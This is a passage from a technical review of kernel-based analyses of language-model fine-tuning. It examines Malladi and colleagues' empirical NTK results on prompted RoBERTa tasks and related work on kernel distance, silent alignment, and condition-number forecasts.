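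| Task | Pretrained | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| Subj | 54.6 | 78.9 | 92.7 | 64% |
| RTE | 53.1 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 46% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |
| TREC | 27.4 | 31.2 | 92.6 | 6% |
| AG News | 68.7 | 67.5 | 86.8 | none |

The two tests gave very different results on TREC. The symmetric sign kernel reached 82.0%, so the pretrained gradient features contain most of what the task requires. But the linearized model reached only 31.2%, so the linear approximation does not describe how fine-tuning reached 92.6%.

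In Malladi and colleagues' experiments with Adam, the linearized model recovered on average less than half of the improvement on RTE, MPQA and AG News, although a sign kernel solved all three tasks in every sample. These averages don't support their claim that the linearized model recovers more than half of the improvement on every task the kernel can solve.

With plain gradient descent and 64 examples per class, the fourteen tasks gave 70 samples. The kernel solved 56 of them, and 37 of those showed kernel behavior. So about a third of the good fits came from runs that did not behave like the kernel, and 18 of those 19 runs failed the linearization test. On Subj, for example, the kernel solved all five samples, but only three passed the linearization test.

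A failed linearization test is not evidence of a new feature either. In the toy network f(x) = uvx, suppose training amplifies the existing feature by raising both weights from 1 to s. The slope rises from 1 to s², but the linearized model predicts 1 + 2(s − 1), so it recovers 2/(s + 1) of the change. This is 67% when s = 2 and 40% when s = 4, so the linearized model can miss more than half of the change even when training only amplifies an existing feature. Overall scale affects accuracy less than it affects the raw output, but a real network that amplifies some features more than others could fail the test for the same reason.

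### What the prompt changes

Without a prompt, the kernel does much worse relative to fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues highlight gaps of up to 16 points on tasks where the gap with a prompt is only about 3. That comparison comes from QQP and is less reliable than it looks. The unprompted kernel's F1 score there was 48.4, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points across the five samples, so it probably did terribly on one or two of them. With Adam and the symmetric sign kernel, the unprompted gap on QQP was only 5.5 points.

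The general pattern doesn't depend on QQP, though. Adding a prompt narrowed the gap on ten of the fourteen tasks. The gap fell from 10.1 to 0.6 points on CR and from 7.9 to 0.5 on SST-2. We would expect this from the paper's theory of natural tasks, because a new classifier layer has no connection to pretraining, however wide the model is.

The four exceptions are AG News, SNLI, MNLI and TREC. On SNLI, the prompt raised the kernel fit and fine-tuning by the same 15.4 points, so the gap between them stayed at 11.8 points. On TREC, the kernel did better without the prompt (81.9% compared with 77.8%), although the paper describes prompted kernels as consistently better.

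These results make it harder to interpret the gap as a sign of new features. On SST-2, the gap is 0.5 points with the prompt and 7.9 without it, even though the pretrained network and the task are the same. Standard fine-tuning may have to build something extra, for example by moving information about sentiment into the summary vector that the classifier reads. But the larger gap could also come from a classifier layer trained on only 128 examples, and nobody examined the models' internals to find out which explanation is right.

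The exact wording of the prompt seems to matter less, as long as the prompt makes sense. With prompts from an automatic search and 16 examples per class, the kernel got 88.6% on SST-2 and fine-tuning got 89.2%. When the prompt was only a blank, the two results were further apart on the sentiment tasks.

### Why five tasks failed

TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA consistently failed to show kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which they think did not make these tasks resemble the fill-in-the-blank task used in pretraining.

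The TREC prompt puts a blank and a colon in front of the question, with label words such as "Human" and "Location", which gives the model very little indication of what belongs in the blank. In MNLI and SNLI, the label word sits between the two sentences, and "Maybe" makes the result ungrammatical. QNLI puts "Yes" or "No" after a question that often can't be answered that way. The MPQA prompt, "It was" followed by a blank, is meant to follow a full sentence or a substantial phrase, but many of the examples are only one or two words long.

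This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did little to test it. The obvious test is to write better prompts for the failed tasks and see whether the gaps close. They tried other prompts on six tasks, but only one of these, QNLI, was among the five failures. With 16 examples per class, its gap was 2.0 points with both the handwritten prompt and the one found by automatic search.

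The other results are mixed. TREC fits the explanation well, since removing its prompt cut the gap from 15.4 to 4.9 points. RTE uses the same template as MNLI and SNLI but only the words "Yes" and "No", and its gap was just 2.4 points, which is consistent with "Maybe" being the problem. However, RTE also has one class fewer, which could also explain the smaller gap. SNLI is harder to explain this way, because removing its prompt didn't change the gap.

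### The entailment puzzle

Malladi and colleagues admit that they can't explain the entailment results. On MNLI and SNLI, the pretrained model gets 48.1% and 49.8%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Their theory suggests that fine-tuning should therefore have little to change and the kernel should do well, yet these are two of the kernel's worst tasks. On QNLI and RTE, the pretrained model does little better than guessing, at 51.2% and 53.1%. The kernel can often solve these tasks, but even then the linearized model describes fine-tuning poorly. They call this a "deeper mystery" about how fine-tuning works on entailment.

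Part of the contrast comes from the 90% rule, which is easier to pass with two classes. The difference is smaller when measured by the share of fine-tuning's improvement that the kernel recovers, which is 75% on QNLI and 85% on RTE, compared with 60% on MNLI and 57% on SNLI. This difference is still the opposite of what the theory suggests.

One possible explanation is that the three-way tasks require a distinction that the pretrained gradient features represent only faintly, such as the difference between a contradiction and an unrelated statement. This would interest a forecaster most, because fine-tuning might then strengthen or build a feature for that distinction. The accuracy figures fit this explanation and a bad prompt equally well.

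### The width check

On the nine tasks that Malladi and colleagues checked, the loss derivative χ did not fall consistently from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large, although the theory of natural tasks would require it to. The only substantial drop was on MR, from 0.32 to 0.25. On QQP, χ rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

Apart from the difference in depth, this test is weak for three reasons. The large model is only a third wider, so even if χ shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, it would fall by just 13%. All nine tasks have two classes, which leaves out TREC, MNLI and SNLI, the tasks where the theory most needs checking. Even a falling average would not have shown that a task is natural, because the definition applies to every example.

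The χ values may also be useful for forecasting. Across the nine tasks, those with a larger χ in RoBERTa-base tended to have a larger kernel gap at 64 examples per class, with a rank correlation of 0.71. For a low kernel score on the same tasks, the correlation with the gap is 0.59. Since χ requires no kernel, adding it to a forecast would take little computation. But nine tasks are far too few to say which signal is better, and both correlations are with the gap, not with the formation of features.

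### Later work on current models

The main limits Malladi and colleagues acknowledge are that they tested one masked model, with specific prompts, on small classification datasets, and that their theory covers only the early stage of training with Adam. They say the computation the kernel requires is the obstacle to extending the study.

Later papers have mostly built on the original results without repeating them. *RoCoFT* (2024) lists the same fine-tuning and kernel scores, then adds kernels computed from selected rows or columns of the weight matrices. With 16 examples per class, these smaller kernels came within 3 points of the full one on six single-text tasks. Wang and colleagues cite the original results as a reason to use kernel regression instead of fine-tuning. Sun and Raskutti ran experiments on GPT-Neo, a text-generating model, to support their theory of why fine-tuning needs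 only a few passes through the data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a check on recent models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each about 64 times the size of RoBERTa-base, during LoRA fine-tuning on a financial sentiment task. The kernels changed, but their cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. They conclude from this that fine-tuning mainly amplifies directions the model already has. Their goal was to choose useful training data, so they used the kernel to rank examples by how much each should help.

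Cosine similarity is a much looser measure than kernel distance because it ignores overall scale. In the toy network whose kernel went from 2xx' to 8xx', the cosine similarity is exactly 1, even though the kernel distance exceeds the threshold of 2.0.

Cosine similarity can also stay high when the kernel changes in ways that matter for the task. Suppose the kernel is the sum of a large part that treats all examples alike and a part one-tenth as large that separates the two classes. If fine-tuning doubled the smaller part, the cosine similarity between the kernels before and after would still be 0.995.

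## When the kernel gap misleads: false alarms and misses

A kernel gap compares two scores, so reading it as a sign of internal change requires evidence from inside the network. In their fourteen-task study, Malladi and colleagues recomputed the kernel at the fine-tuned weights and reported the kernel distance on test examples. If changed features cause large gaps, the tasks with large gaps should also have large distances.

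Kernel distance is only a proxy for feature learning. Nobody in the study looked for new internal features, and a kernel can grow without them, as it did in the toy network when a hidden unit went from computing x to computing 2x. The comparison can therefore show only whether the gap is associated with changes in the gradient features. Here, a false alarm is a large gap on a task whose kernel changed little, and a miss is a small gap on a task whose kernel changed a lot.

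### Gap and distance on the fourteen tasks

The table covers plain gradient descent with a prompt, at 16 and 64 examples per class. Standard deviations across the five training samples are in parentheses.

| Task | Gap, 16 | Distance, 16 | Gap, 64 | Distance, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.7 | 0.39 (0.14) | 0.5 | 0.66 (0.31) |
| SST-5 | 1.0 | 0.70 (0.35) | −0.2 | 0.97 (0.55) |
| MR | −1.5 | 0.14 (0.09) | −0.8 | 0.37 (0.18) |
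| CR | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.03) | 0.6 | 0.66 (0.43) |
| MPQA | 6.9 | 0.56 (0.12) | 3.6 | 0.44 (0.09) |
| Subj | −0.1 | 0.60 (0.31) | 1.5 | 1.04 (0.19) |
| TREC | 24.3 | 2.87 (1.27) | 15.4 | 9.63 (13.36) |
| AG News | 2.1 | 3.52 (4.44) | 1.2 | 1.74 (0.60) |
| MNLI | 6.2 | 1.26 (0.20) | 8.3 | 1.62 (0.19) |
| SNLI | 7.9 | 0.58 (0.17) | 11.8 | 0.75 (0.04) |
| QNLI | 2.0 | 0.67 (0.14) | 5.5 | 0.89 (0.42) |
| RTE | 0.0 | 0.40 (0.25) | 2.4 | 1.04 (0.16) |
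| MRPC (F1) | 0.5 | 0.65 (0.32) | 3.6 | 1.41 (0.53) |
| QQP (F1) | 3.9 | 0.79 (0.39) | 2.8 | 1.00 (0.14) |

Malladi and colleagues did not correlate the gaps with the distances, but the averages in the table give a rank correlation of 0.60 with 16 examples per class and 0.44 with 64. Leaving out TREC lowers these to 0.52 and 0.30. The same calculation for Adam and the symmetric sign kernel gives 0.66 and 0.40. With only fourteen tasks, a correlation of 0.44 or stronger would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the link is loose at best.

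Suppose a forecaster knew the gaps in advance and predicted a kernel distance above 2.0, the study's cutoff for fixed features, whenever the gap exceeded 5 points. With 64 examples per class, this rule flags TREC, SNLI, MNLI and QNLI, but only TREC's distance was above 2.0. With 16 examples per class, it flags TREC, SNLI, MPQA and MNLI. It is again right only about TREC, and it misses AG News.

### TREC, SNLI and AG News

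TREC has the largest gap at both sizes and, with 64 examples, by far the largest distance. But the average distance of 9.63 can't describe a typical sample, because the standard deviation is 13.36. Four samples near 3 and one near 35 would give roughly these figures. All five samples exceeded 2.0, so only the size of the change is uncertain. With Adam and the symmetric sign kernel, TREC's distance was only 1.38, which counts as fixed. The sign kernel ignores the sizes of the gradients, so it doesn't change when a gradient only grows, although the different optimizer may also have contributed to the lower distance.

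The gradients on SNLI must have changed enough to matter, although its gap of 11.8 points and distance of 0.75 make it look like a clear false alarm. In the same runs, all five SNLI samples passed the fixed-features test but failed the linearization test, and both results can't be right if "fixed" is taken literally. The change in a network's output is the sum, along the path from the old weights to the new ones, of the gradient times each small movement. If the gradients had stayed the same along that path, the linearized model would have been exact, but it was far from exact.

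Kernel distance can miss such a change because the kernel contains only inner products between gradients. For example, suppose the toy network f(x) = uvx starts at u = 1 and v = 0.5, with a target slope of −0.5. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps ends at u = 1 and v = −0.5. The kernel value u² + v² is 1.25 both before and after training, so the kernel distance is zero, even though the gradient for u has reversed sign. The cosine similarity between each test input's gradients at the two sets of weights measures the change directly. In this example it is 0.6.

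AG News is the reverse case, with a gap of 2.1 points and a distance of 3.52 at 16 examples per class. The spread in distance is again larger than the average, and four samples near 1.5 plus one near 12 would produce about the same numbers, so a single run may account for the miss. But with 64 examples per class, AG News still had the second-largest distance of all the tasks and a gap of only 1.2 points. Repeat measurements should report the distance for every sample, or at least the median, because one extreme run can dominate an average of five.

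### Can a distance below 2.0 mean "fixed"?

A distance of 0.75 means that the average entry changed by three quarters of its original size, so it is hard to call the kernel fixed. The cutoff of 2.0 is even more permissive. If every entry of the kernel fell to zero, the distance would be only 1.0, and the features would still count as fixed. Doubling every entry also gives 1.0, while tripling every entry or reversing its sign gives 2.0.

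The measure can also be too strict, because it divides by the original entry. Suppose 99 of 100 entries change by 10% and the last one goes from 0.01 to 1. The last entry has a relative change of 99, which brings the average relative change to 1.09. Two unrelated texts can easily have a kernel value near zero, so a few such pairs may account for much of a large distance.

More seriously, kernel distance doesn't distinguish growth in the kernel from a change in its shape. Suppose there are four reviews, two positive and two negative, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with each of the others, so the kernel treats them all alike. If training triples every entry, the distance is 2.0, but a kernel fit without a ridge penalty makes the same corrections as before. If training instead reduces the entries between positive and negative reviews to zero, the distance is only 0.5, although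 the kernel now separates the classes.

A better measure for this purpose is the alignment between the kernel and the labels, which Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, define as

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²)

where y lists the labels, here +1 and −1, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant leaves the alignment unchanged. In the example it starts at 0.19, stays at 0.19 when every entry triples, and rises to 0.67 when the kernel separates the classes. Kernel distance ranks the two changes the other way around.

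Researchers still use relative kernel distance on newer models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) computes the eNTK of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning, using its MLP layers and 256 samples. It compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and concludes that the reinforcement learning was lazy. The paper also measures how far the hidden representations rotated, and finds that the rotation was consistently small under reinforcement learning, so its conclusion doesn't depend on kernel distance alone. The fourteen-task study lacks a second measurement of this kind.

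### A bad prompt can create a gap

Some gaps have causes that have nothing to do with missing features, and the prompt is the best-documented one. Malladi and colleagues compared three prompts on six tasks, with 16 examples per class. One was handwritten, one came from an automatic search, and the third was a "null prompt", which adds only a blank after the text and, on the sentiment tasks, keeps the label words "great" and "terrible". These are the gaps under plain gradient descent:

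| Task | Handwritten | Automatic search | Null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| MR | −1.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| CR | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| QNLI | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| RTE | 0.0 | 4.2 | −1.4 |
| QQP (F1) | 3.9 | −1.2 | 0.2 |

On SST-2, replacing the handwritten prompt with a null prompt lowered the kernel's accuracy from 88.3% to 78.3%, while fine-tuning accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.1%. The pretrained weights and the reviews were the same. The handwritten prompt shows that the pretrained gradient features could already support 88% accuracy, so the gap under the null prompt was not good evidence that fine-tuning would learn a new sentiment feature. Fine-tuning may just have taught the model to treat the blank as a place for an opinion. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the task stops being natural without a meaningful prompt, which fits this reading, but they did not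 look inside the model.

The changes on RTE and QQP are harder to interpret. Scores on these tasks varied by several points between training samples, so a shift of 4 or 5 points in the gap could be partly noise. The null prompt also closed the gap on QQP by lowering the fine-tuned score from 62.1 to 57.6, while the kernel fit hardly changed.

On TREC, the prompt itself seems to be the problem. The kernel fit was better without it at 64 examples per class, and the effect is clearer at 512. There, fine-tuning reached 97.2% with or without the prompt, but the kernel fit reached 88.2% with it and 93.3% without it. The prompt therefore widened the gap from 3.9 to 9.0 points without changing the fine-tuned accuracy.

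The obvious check before forecasting is to fit the kernel with several sensible prompts, and once with a trained classifier layer in place of the prompt. If any of these fits does well, the pretrained gradient features can solve the task, and a poor fit with another prompt is weak evidence of a missing feature. If every fit does poorly, a feature isn't necessarily missing, because all the prompts could be bad. Even when one prompt gives a good fit, fine-tuning with a worse one may still change the features.

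### A failed solver can look like a missing feature

With 16 examples per class, the asymmetric sign kernel scored 22.7% on TREC and the symmetric one scored 58.1%. Fine-tuning with Adam reached 79.6%, so the gap was 56.9 or 21.5 points, depending on the kernel. Malladi and colleagues attribute the asymmetric kernel's low score to the solver, which is plausible.

In an asymmetric kernel, K(x,x') and K(x',x) can differ, so the solver assigns two coefficients, αᵢ and βᵢ, to each training example. It finds them from a pair of linear equations:

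α/γ + Hβ = 1 and Hᵀα + β/γ = 1

Each entry Hᵢⱼ is the kernel value for examples i and j multiplied by both of their labels, and γ controls the regularization. If the kernel were symmetric, the two sets of coefficients would be equal and the method would reduce to ridge regression with a ridge of 1/γ. The solution gives two predictors, and Malladi and colleagues keep the one that uses K(x,X) because it matches how a SignGD step on a training example affects a new input. The method uses squared loss, but they fitted the symmetric kernels with logistic loss, so the two scores come from different losses as well as different kernels.

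The pretrained model gets 27.4% on TREC without any fitting, and a fit that can fall back on the pretrained output shouldn't do worse than that. This is the best evidence that something went wrong. The fit's score was no better with 64 examples per class. Yet the same solver worked well on TREC without a prompt, scoring 64.6% with 16 examples per class, compared with 63.5% for the symmetric kernel. The method can evidently handle six classes, and the failure comes from an unexplained interaction with the prompted kernel.

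The first check is therefore to compare every kernel fit with the pretrained model, which requires no extra computation. The second is to test the solver on a problem with a known solution. This involves choosing a random coefficient for each training example, computing the resulting outputs on the training and test inputs, and giving the solver only the training outputs. If the kernel matrix is invertible and the regularization is close to zero, the solver should recover the test outputs almost exactly. If it can't, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the features.

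### The gap depends on the number of examples

The third cause of error can produce both false alarms and misses. The table shows how four tasks changed as the number of examples per class rose from 16 to 64 to 512. The figures for 512 examples are averages of three training samples instead of five.

| Task | Kernel fit | Fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (F1) | 73.4, 79.2, 80.7 | 73.9, 82.8, 89.2 | 0.5, 3.6, 8.5 |
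| MNLI | 53.0, 60.4, 67.4 | 59.2, 68.7, 78.4 | 6.2, 8.3, 11.0 |
| SNLI | 57.8, 65.5, 74.6 | 65.7, 77.3, 83.9 | 7.9, 11.8, 9.3 |
| TREC | 56.0, 77.8, 88.2 | 80.3, 93.2, 97.2 | 24.3, 15.4, 9.0 |

On MRPC, a forecaster with 16 examples per class would have seen almost no gap. With 512, the gap was 8.5 points, because fine-tuning kept improving while the kernel nearly stopped improving. On TREC, the gap shrank with each increase in examples as the kernel caught up, so a large part of the original gap came from having too few examples. At 512 examples per class, the gaps on MRPC, SNLI and TREC were within a point of each other.

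F1 is also a problem as a metric for MRPC. About two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered yes would score about 80. The kernel's 80.7 with 512 examples per class is hardly better, but it would meet the study's criterion for a solved task because it is just over 90% of the fine-tuned score. The small gap at 16 examples is even less informative, since both methods scored lower than a model that always answered yes.

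Runs with more examples also trained for longer. On MRPC, training took 1,024 steps with 16 examples per class and 32,768 steps with 512. The larger gap could come from the extra data, the extra steps in which features could change, or both. Training on the smaller set for 32,768 steps would help separate the two effects.

To check for this before fine-tuning, a forecaster can fit the kernel on training sets of several sizes, as the results for linear networks suggested. Going from 64 to 512 examples per class raised the kernel's score by 10.4 points on TREC and 9.1 on SNLI, but only 1.5 on MRPC. A curve that flattens well below the expected fine-tuned accuracy is better evidence of a missing feature than a single low score. The forecaster should also compare each point on the curve with the best score possible from giving every example the same label.

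### A larger learning rate can move features without opening a gap

A small gap can occur even when training doesn't follow the kernel, as happened on AG News with Adam. With 64 examples per class, the symmetric sign kernel came within 0.9 points of fine-tuning, but the linearized model at the final weights did no better than the pretrained model. Malladi and colleagues attribute the linearized model's failure to the best-performing learning rate being too large, since the kernel's success suggests that a very small rate could also solve the task.

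They tried only three learning rates for Adam, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, and reported no run at a much smaller rate. The explanation therefore remains a conjecture, but it is easy to test by fine-tuning again at a tenth of the chosen rate, with enough extra steps to reach the same training loss, and evaluating the linearized model at the end. If accuracy stays near 87% and the linearized model now reaches about the same accuracy, then the earlier movement in the features was a side effect of the learning rate and the task didn't require it.

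Experiments on image classifiers support the general idea. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) trained small networks at different learning rates, stopping each one when its training loss reached 0.01, then used the kernel at the trained weights to train a new classifier. Kernels from networks trained at larger learning rates generally gave lower test error, although the networks had all fitted their training data equally well. These networks started from random weights, so the size of the effect may be different in fine-tuning. Still, the result means that a forecast about features should specify the learning rate, as the forecast template does. Specifying only "the best rate in the search" leaves open how far the features are likely to move.

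### Features can move while a kernel still describes the network

The kernel from the end of training can describe a trained network accurately even when training has changed the features. Atanasov and colleagues call one way this happens "silent alignment". In networks that start with very small weights, the kernel aligns with the task while it is still tiny and the loss has hardly fallen. It then grows without changing shape as the network learns the task. The final network is close to the solution of kernel regression with the final kernel.

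They work this out for a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = aᵀWx. The data are whitened, meaning rescaled so that every direction in the data has the same variance, and the target is a linear function with direction β and strength s. The kernel is

K(x,x') = xᵀWᵀWx' + |a|² xᵀx'

The second term is equally strong in every direction, but the first can change. Early in training W begins to point along β, and the kernel approaches a multiple of xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x', which is twice as strong along the task direction as along any other. This alignment takes a time of about 1/s, but the loss begins to fall only at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the starting weights. With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the kernel aligns at about time 1 and the loss begins to fall at about time 9. Over the whole run, the kernel's scale grows by a factor of around 10,000.

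This is an extreme miss for the kernel gap. Atanasov and colleagues note that in the linear case, kernel regression without a ridge gives the final function at every point along the training path. The gap is therefore zero, even though the kernel distance is in the thousands and training has reorganized the hidden layer around the task.

Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 whitened images. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled by about step 50, but the loss didn't begin to fall until about step 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. They also found signs of this early alignment in a larger image network trained with Adam.

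Silent alignment is fragile. If the input data isn't whitened, the kernel first turns in one direction and then turns again while the loss is falling, so the final kernel describes the network less accurately. In experiments on unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel still described the network much better than the initial kernel did. Pretrained language models also don't start with tiny weights, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning them follows this pattern. If it did, a forecaster could detect the change early by measuring the kernel's alignment with the labels at the pretrained weights and again after a few dozen steps, before the loss has changed much.

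Long found a similar order of events in more ordinary training, where networks learned to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, or cats from dogs. For a fully connected network on the digits and a convolutional network on the cats and dogs, the kernel improved greatly in the first few passes through the data. A new classifier trained on the network's current kernel then had a much lower test error than the network itself, until the network caught up. For the convolutional network on the digits, the initial kernel was already good, and training improved it only a little.

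Training also changed which properties of the images the kernel responded to. Long swapped the top-left and bottom-right quarters of each test image, which preserves local detail but disrupts the overall arrangement, and measured how similar the gradient features were before and after the swap. In the convolutional networks, this similarity fell with training, so the gradient features had come to depend more on the whole image. This kind of measurement gives some idea of what changed, which a single kernel distance can't.

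Long's method also suggests a way to look for the cause of a gap after a run has finished, by fitting the task twice with the same examples and solver, first with the kernel at the pretrained weights and then with the kernel at the fine-tuned weights. The second fit has to leave out the fine-tuned model's own output, since it would otherwise start with the right answers. The ridge should be a fixed fraction of each kernel's largest eigenvalue, so that an increase in the kernel's scale alone doesn't count as an improvement. If the second fit closes the gap on held-out examples, the gradient features changed in a way that helps with the task. If it does as badly as the first, the solver or a shortage of examples is a more likely cause. Malladi and colleagues published the distance between the two kernels but no fit with the second one, so the results of this test are still missing for all fourteen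 tasks.

Even a second fit that closes the gap wouldn't show whether training created a new feature or strengthened an old one relative to the others. Telling these apart requires looking for a particular feature. The LessWrong post *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* examines the leading eigenvectors of the kernel at the end of training. One can compare each eigenvector's score for each example with how strongly a known feature is present in that example. In toy models with known features, the leading eigenvectors matched those features, apart from modest rotations.

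For the SNLI forecast, one could mark which test pairs mention different numbers of people and compare these marks with the leading eigenvectors before and after fine-tuning. A match that appears only afterward would make the named feature more plausible but wouldn't confirm it, because a variable can appear in a network's gradients without appearing in its activations, as in the toy network that starts with u = 0 and v = 1.

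## Results with other models and training methods

Researchers have also used kernels and linearized models to make forecasts for image networks, newer language models and reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these forecasts concern accuracy, or how tasks or networks rank by accuracy. A few studies measured how the kernel or the hidden features changed, but none of the studies discussed here predicted a specific internal feature and then looked for it.

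### A penalty that keeps fine-tuning near its linearization

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add the penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where the constant ρ sets the penalty's strength. They switch it off whenever moving farther from the pretrained weights would lower the loss, so that it doesn't undo useful progress.

They then prove a limit on how far the network's outputs can drift from those of a linearized model trained on the same data. For squared loss and gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the distance after training time t is at most

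b (t − (1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ)

The factor b is larger when the pretrained model starts with a bigger error, when its outputs are more sensitive to the weights, and when its gradients change faster as the weights move. The limit grows with the square of the training time, but adding a penalty eventually slows this to growth in proportion to the time.

No penalty can reduce the limit to zero, because the proof applies the penalty only to the real network. If ρ is very large, the network keeps its pretrained outputs while the linearized model keeps learning, so the two diverge. It is also hard to tell how tight the limit is in practice, because the theorem depends on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, but the appendix on this assumption estimates their sensitivity to the input.

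The experiments used LoRA at rank 8 on RoBERTa-base, with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and the usual classification loss. The theorem covers neither AdamW nor this loss. The table shows results for five of the eight penalty strengths on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. "Distance" measures how far the fine-tuned model's outputs are from the linearized model's.

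| Penalty ρ | CoLA distance | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.15 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.24 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

On CoLA, the strongest penalty reduced the distance by 28% but lowered accuracy by 5 points. A penalty of 10 achieved most of that reduction with almost no loss of accuracy. Even on CoLA, the distance didn't fall steadily as the penalty increased. It rose from 1.25 at a penalty of 2 to 1.39 at a penalty of 5.

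SST-2 is a clearer exception. A penalty of 1 cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.52, but the outputs ended up farther from those of the linearized model than they did with no penalty. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the linear approximation is good just because the weights moved little.

A forecaster who controls the training run could still use a moderate penalty to make a kernel-based forecast more trustworthy, but this changes the run. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis applies only to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, and that they have not established how close ordinary fine-tuning stays to its linearization.

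### A condition number as a forecast

The second half of the same paper is about forecasting accuracy before training. The forecast uses the kernel's condition number, with a ridge λ added to both eigenvalues:

(μ_max + λ)/(μ_min + λ)

Here μ_max and μ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a kernel computed on 32 random training examples without their labels, and λ is always 0.0001. A low score is supposed to mean that fine-tuning will go well.

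Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compared this condition number with accuracy after 10 epochs on CoLA, SST-2, Yelp reviews and IMDb reviews. They repeated the comparison for four choices of which attention weights to train. Each cell in the table gives the condition number, then the accuracy.

| Trained weights | CoLA | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and values, layer 0 | 11,618; 73.15 | 5,195; 83.48 | 274; 88.20 | 179; 89.56 |
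| Queries and values, layers 0 and 11 | 9,490; 73.15 | 6,413; 82.79 | 4,167; 88.24 | 5,899; 89.50 |
| Queries and values, layers 0, 5 and 11 | 7,503; 73.44 | 6,792; 82.68 | 1,336; 88.21 | 1,277; 89.49 |
| Keys, layers 0, 5 and 11 | 2,320; 73.25 | 451; 83.60 | 39; 88.23 | 9.6; 89.49 |

In three of the four rows, datasets with lower condition numbers always have higher accuracy. In the second row, Yelp has the lower condition number but IMDb has the higher accuracy. The paper describes the correlation in that row as perfect, which is true for held-out loss but not for accuracy.

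This evidence is weaker than it looks because the order of accuracy is the same in every row, which makes the four rows close to one test repeated. Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a useless score would get the order right about 4% of the time.

Four datasets aren't enough to separate the quality of the kernel from the difficulty of the task. Ranking them by average text length, from longest to shortest (IMDb, Yelp, SST-2, CoLA), gives the right order of accuracy in all four rows without any kernel. RoBERTa also handles sentiment tasks well, and CoLA, the only task that isn't about sentiment, had the lowest accuracy.

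Within a single dataset, where difficulty is constant, the relationship between condition number and accuracy mostly disappears. On IMDb, the condition number ranges from 9.6 to 5,899, while accuracy varies by only 0.07 points. Results on SST-2 follow the expected order, but accuracy varies by less than a point. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues consider these comparisons unfair because they kept the ridge fixed, although the right value depends on the number and kind of weights trained. They may be right, but then the score in its current form can't be used to choose which weights to train. For that purpose they propose a separate rule, based on how much each candidate layer would raise the largest eigenvalue.

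The theory doesn't explain the correlation either. They prove that the squared training error of a kernel fit lies between

(λ‖y‖/(λ + μ_max))² and (λ‖y‖/(λ + μ_min))²

They also report that the smallest eigenvalue is almost always close to zero. The upper limit on the error is then about ‖y‖², the error of a model that always outputs zero, and the condition number is effectively the largest eigenvalue divided by the ridge. Increasing the largest eigenvalue reduces the lower limit on the error, so if anything the theorem suggests that a high condition number should go with better training, the opposite of what they observed.

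The appendix has results for two small text-generating models, with LoRA on the keys of layers 0, 5 and 11:

| Model | Dataset | Condition number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CoLA | 83 | 71.0 |
| GPT-2 | IMDb | 36 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2 | Yelp | 35 | 87.6 |
| OPT-125M | SST-2 | 910 | 64.8 |
| OPT-125M | CoLA | 720 | 69.1 |
| OPT-125M | Yelp | 310 | 82.1 |
| OPT-125M | IMDb | 210 | 70.0 |

The condition numbers put the GPT-2 datasets in the right order, but the difference between 35 and 36 is too small to be meaningful, since five random draws of 32 examples in a separate test of the method gave condition numbers between 26 and 37. On OPT-125M, the dataset with the lowest condition number scored 12 points below the one with the second lowest. The model's 69.1% on CoLA is what it would get by calling every sentence acceptable, so it may have learned nothing from that dataset.

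One also cannot compare condition numbers between models. On CoLA, with the same choice of weights, RoBERTa-base has by far the highest condition number of the three models (2,320) and also the best accuracy.

The method's advantage is speed. Computing the kernel took 33 seconds on CoLA, compared with 187 seconds for fine-tuning. On Yelp, which has far more training data, it took about 4 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours. At that speed, even a rough score could be useful for spotting settings that are likely to fail. Golikov and colleagues make a similar point about condition numbers computed on small samples of data, which are noisy and possibly biased but may be good enough to rule out the worst candidates.

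### Why the labels matter

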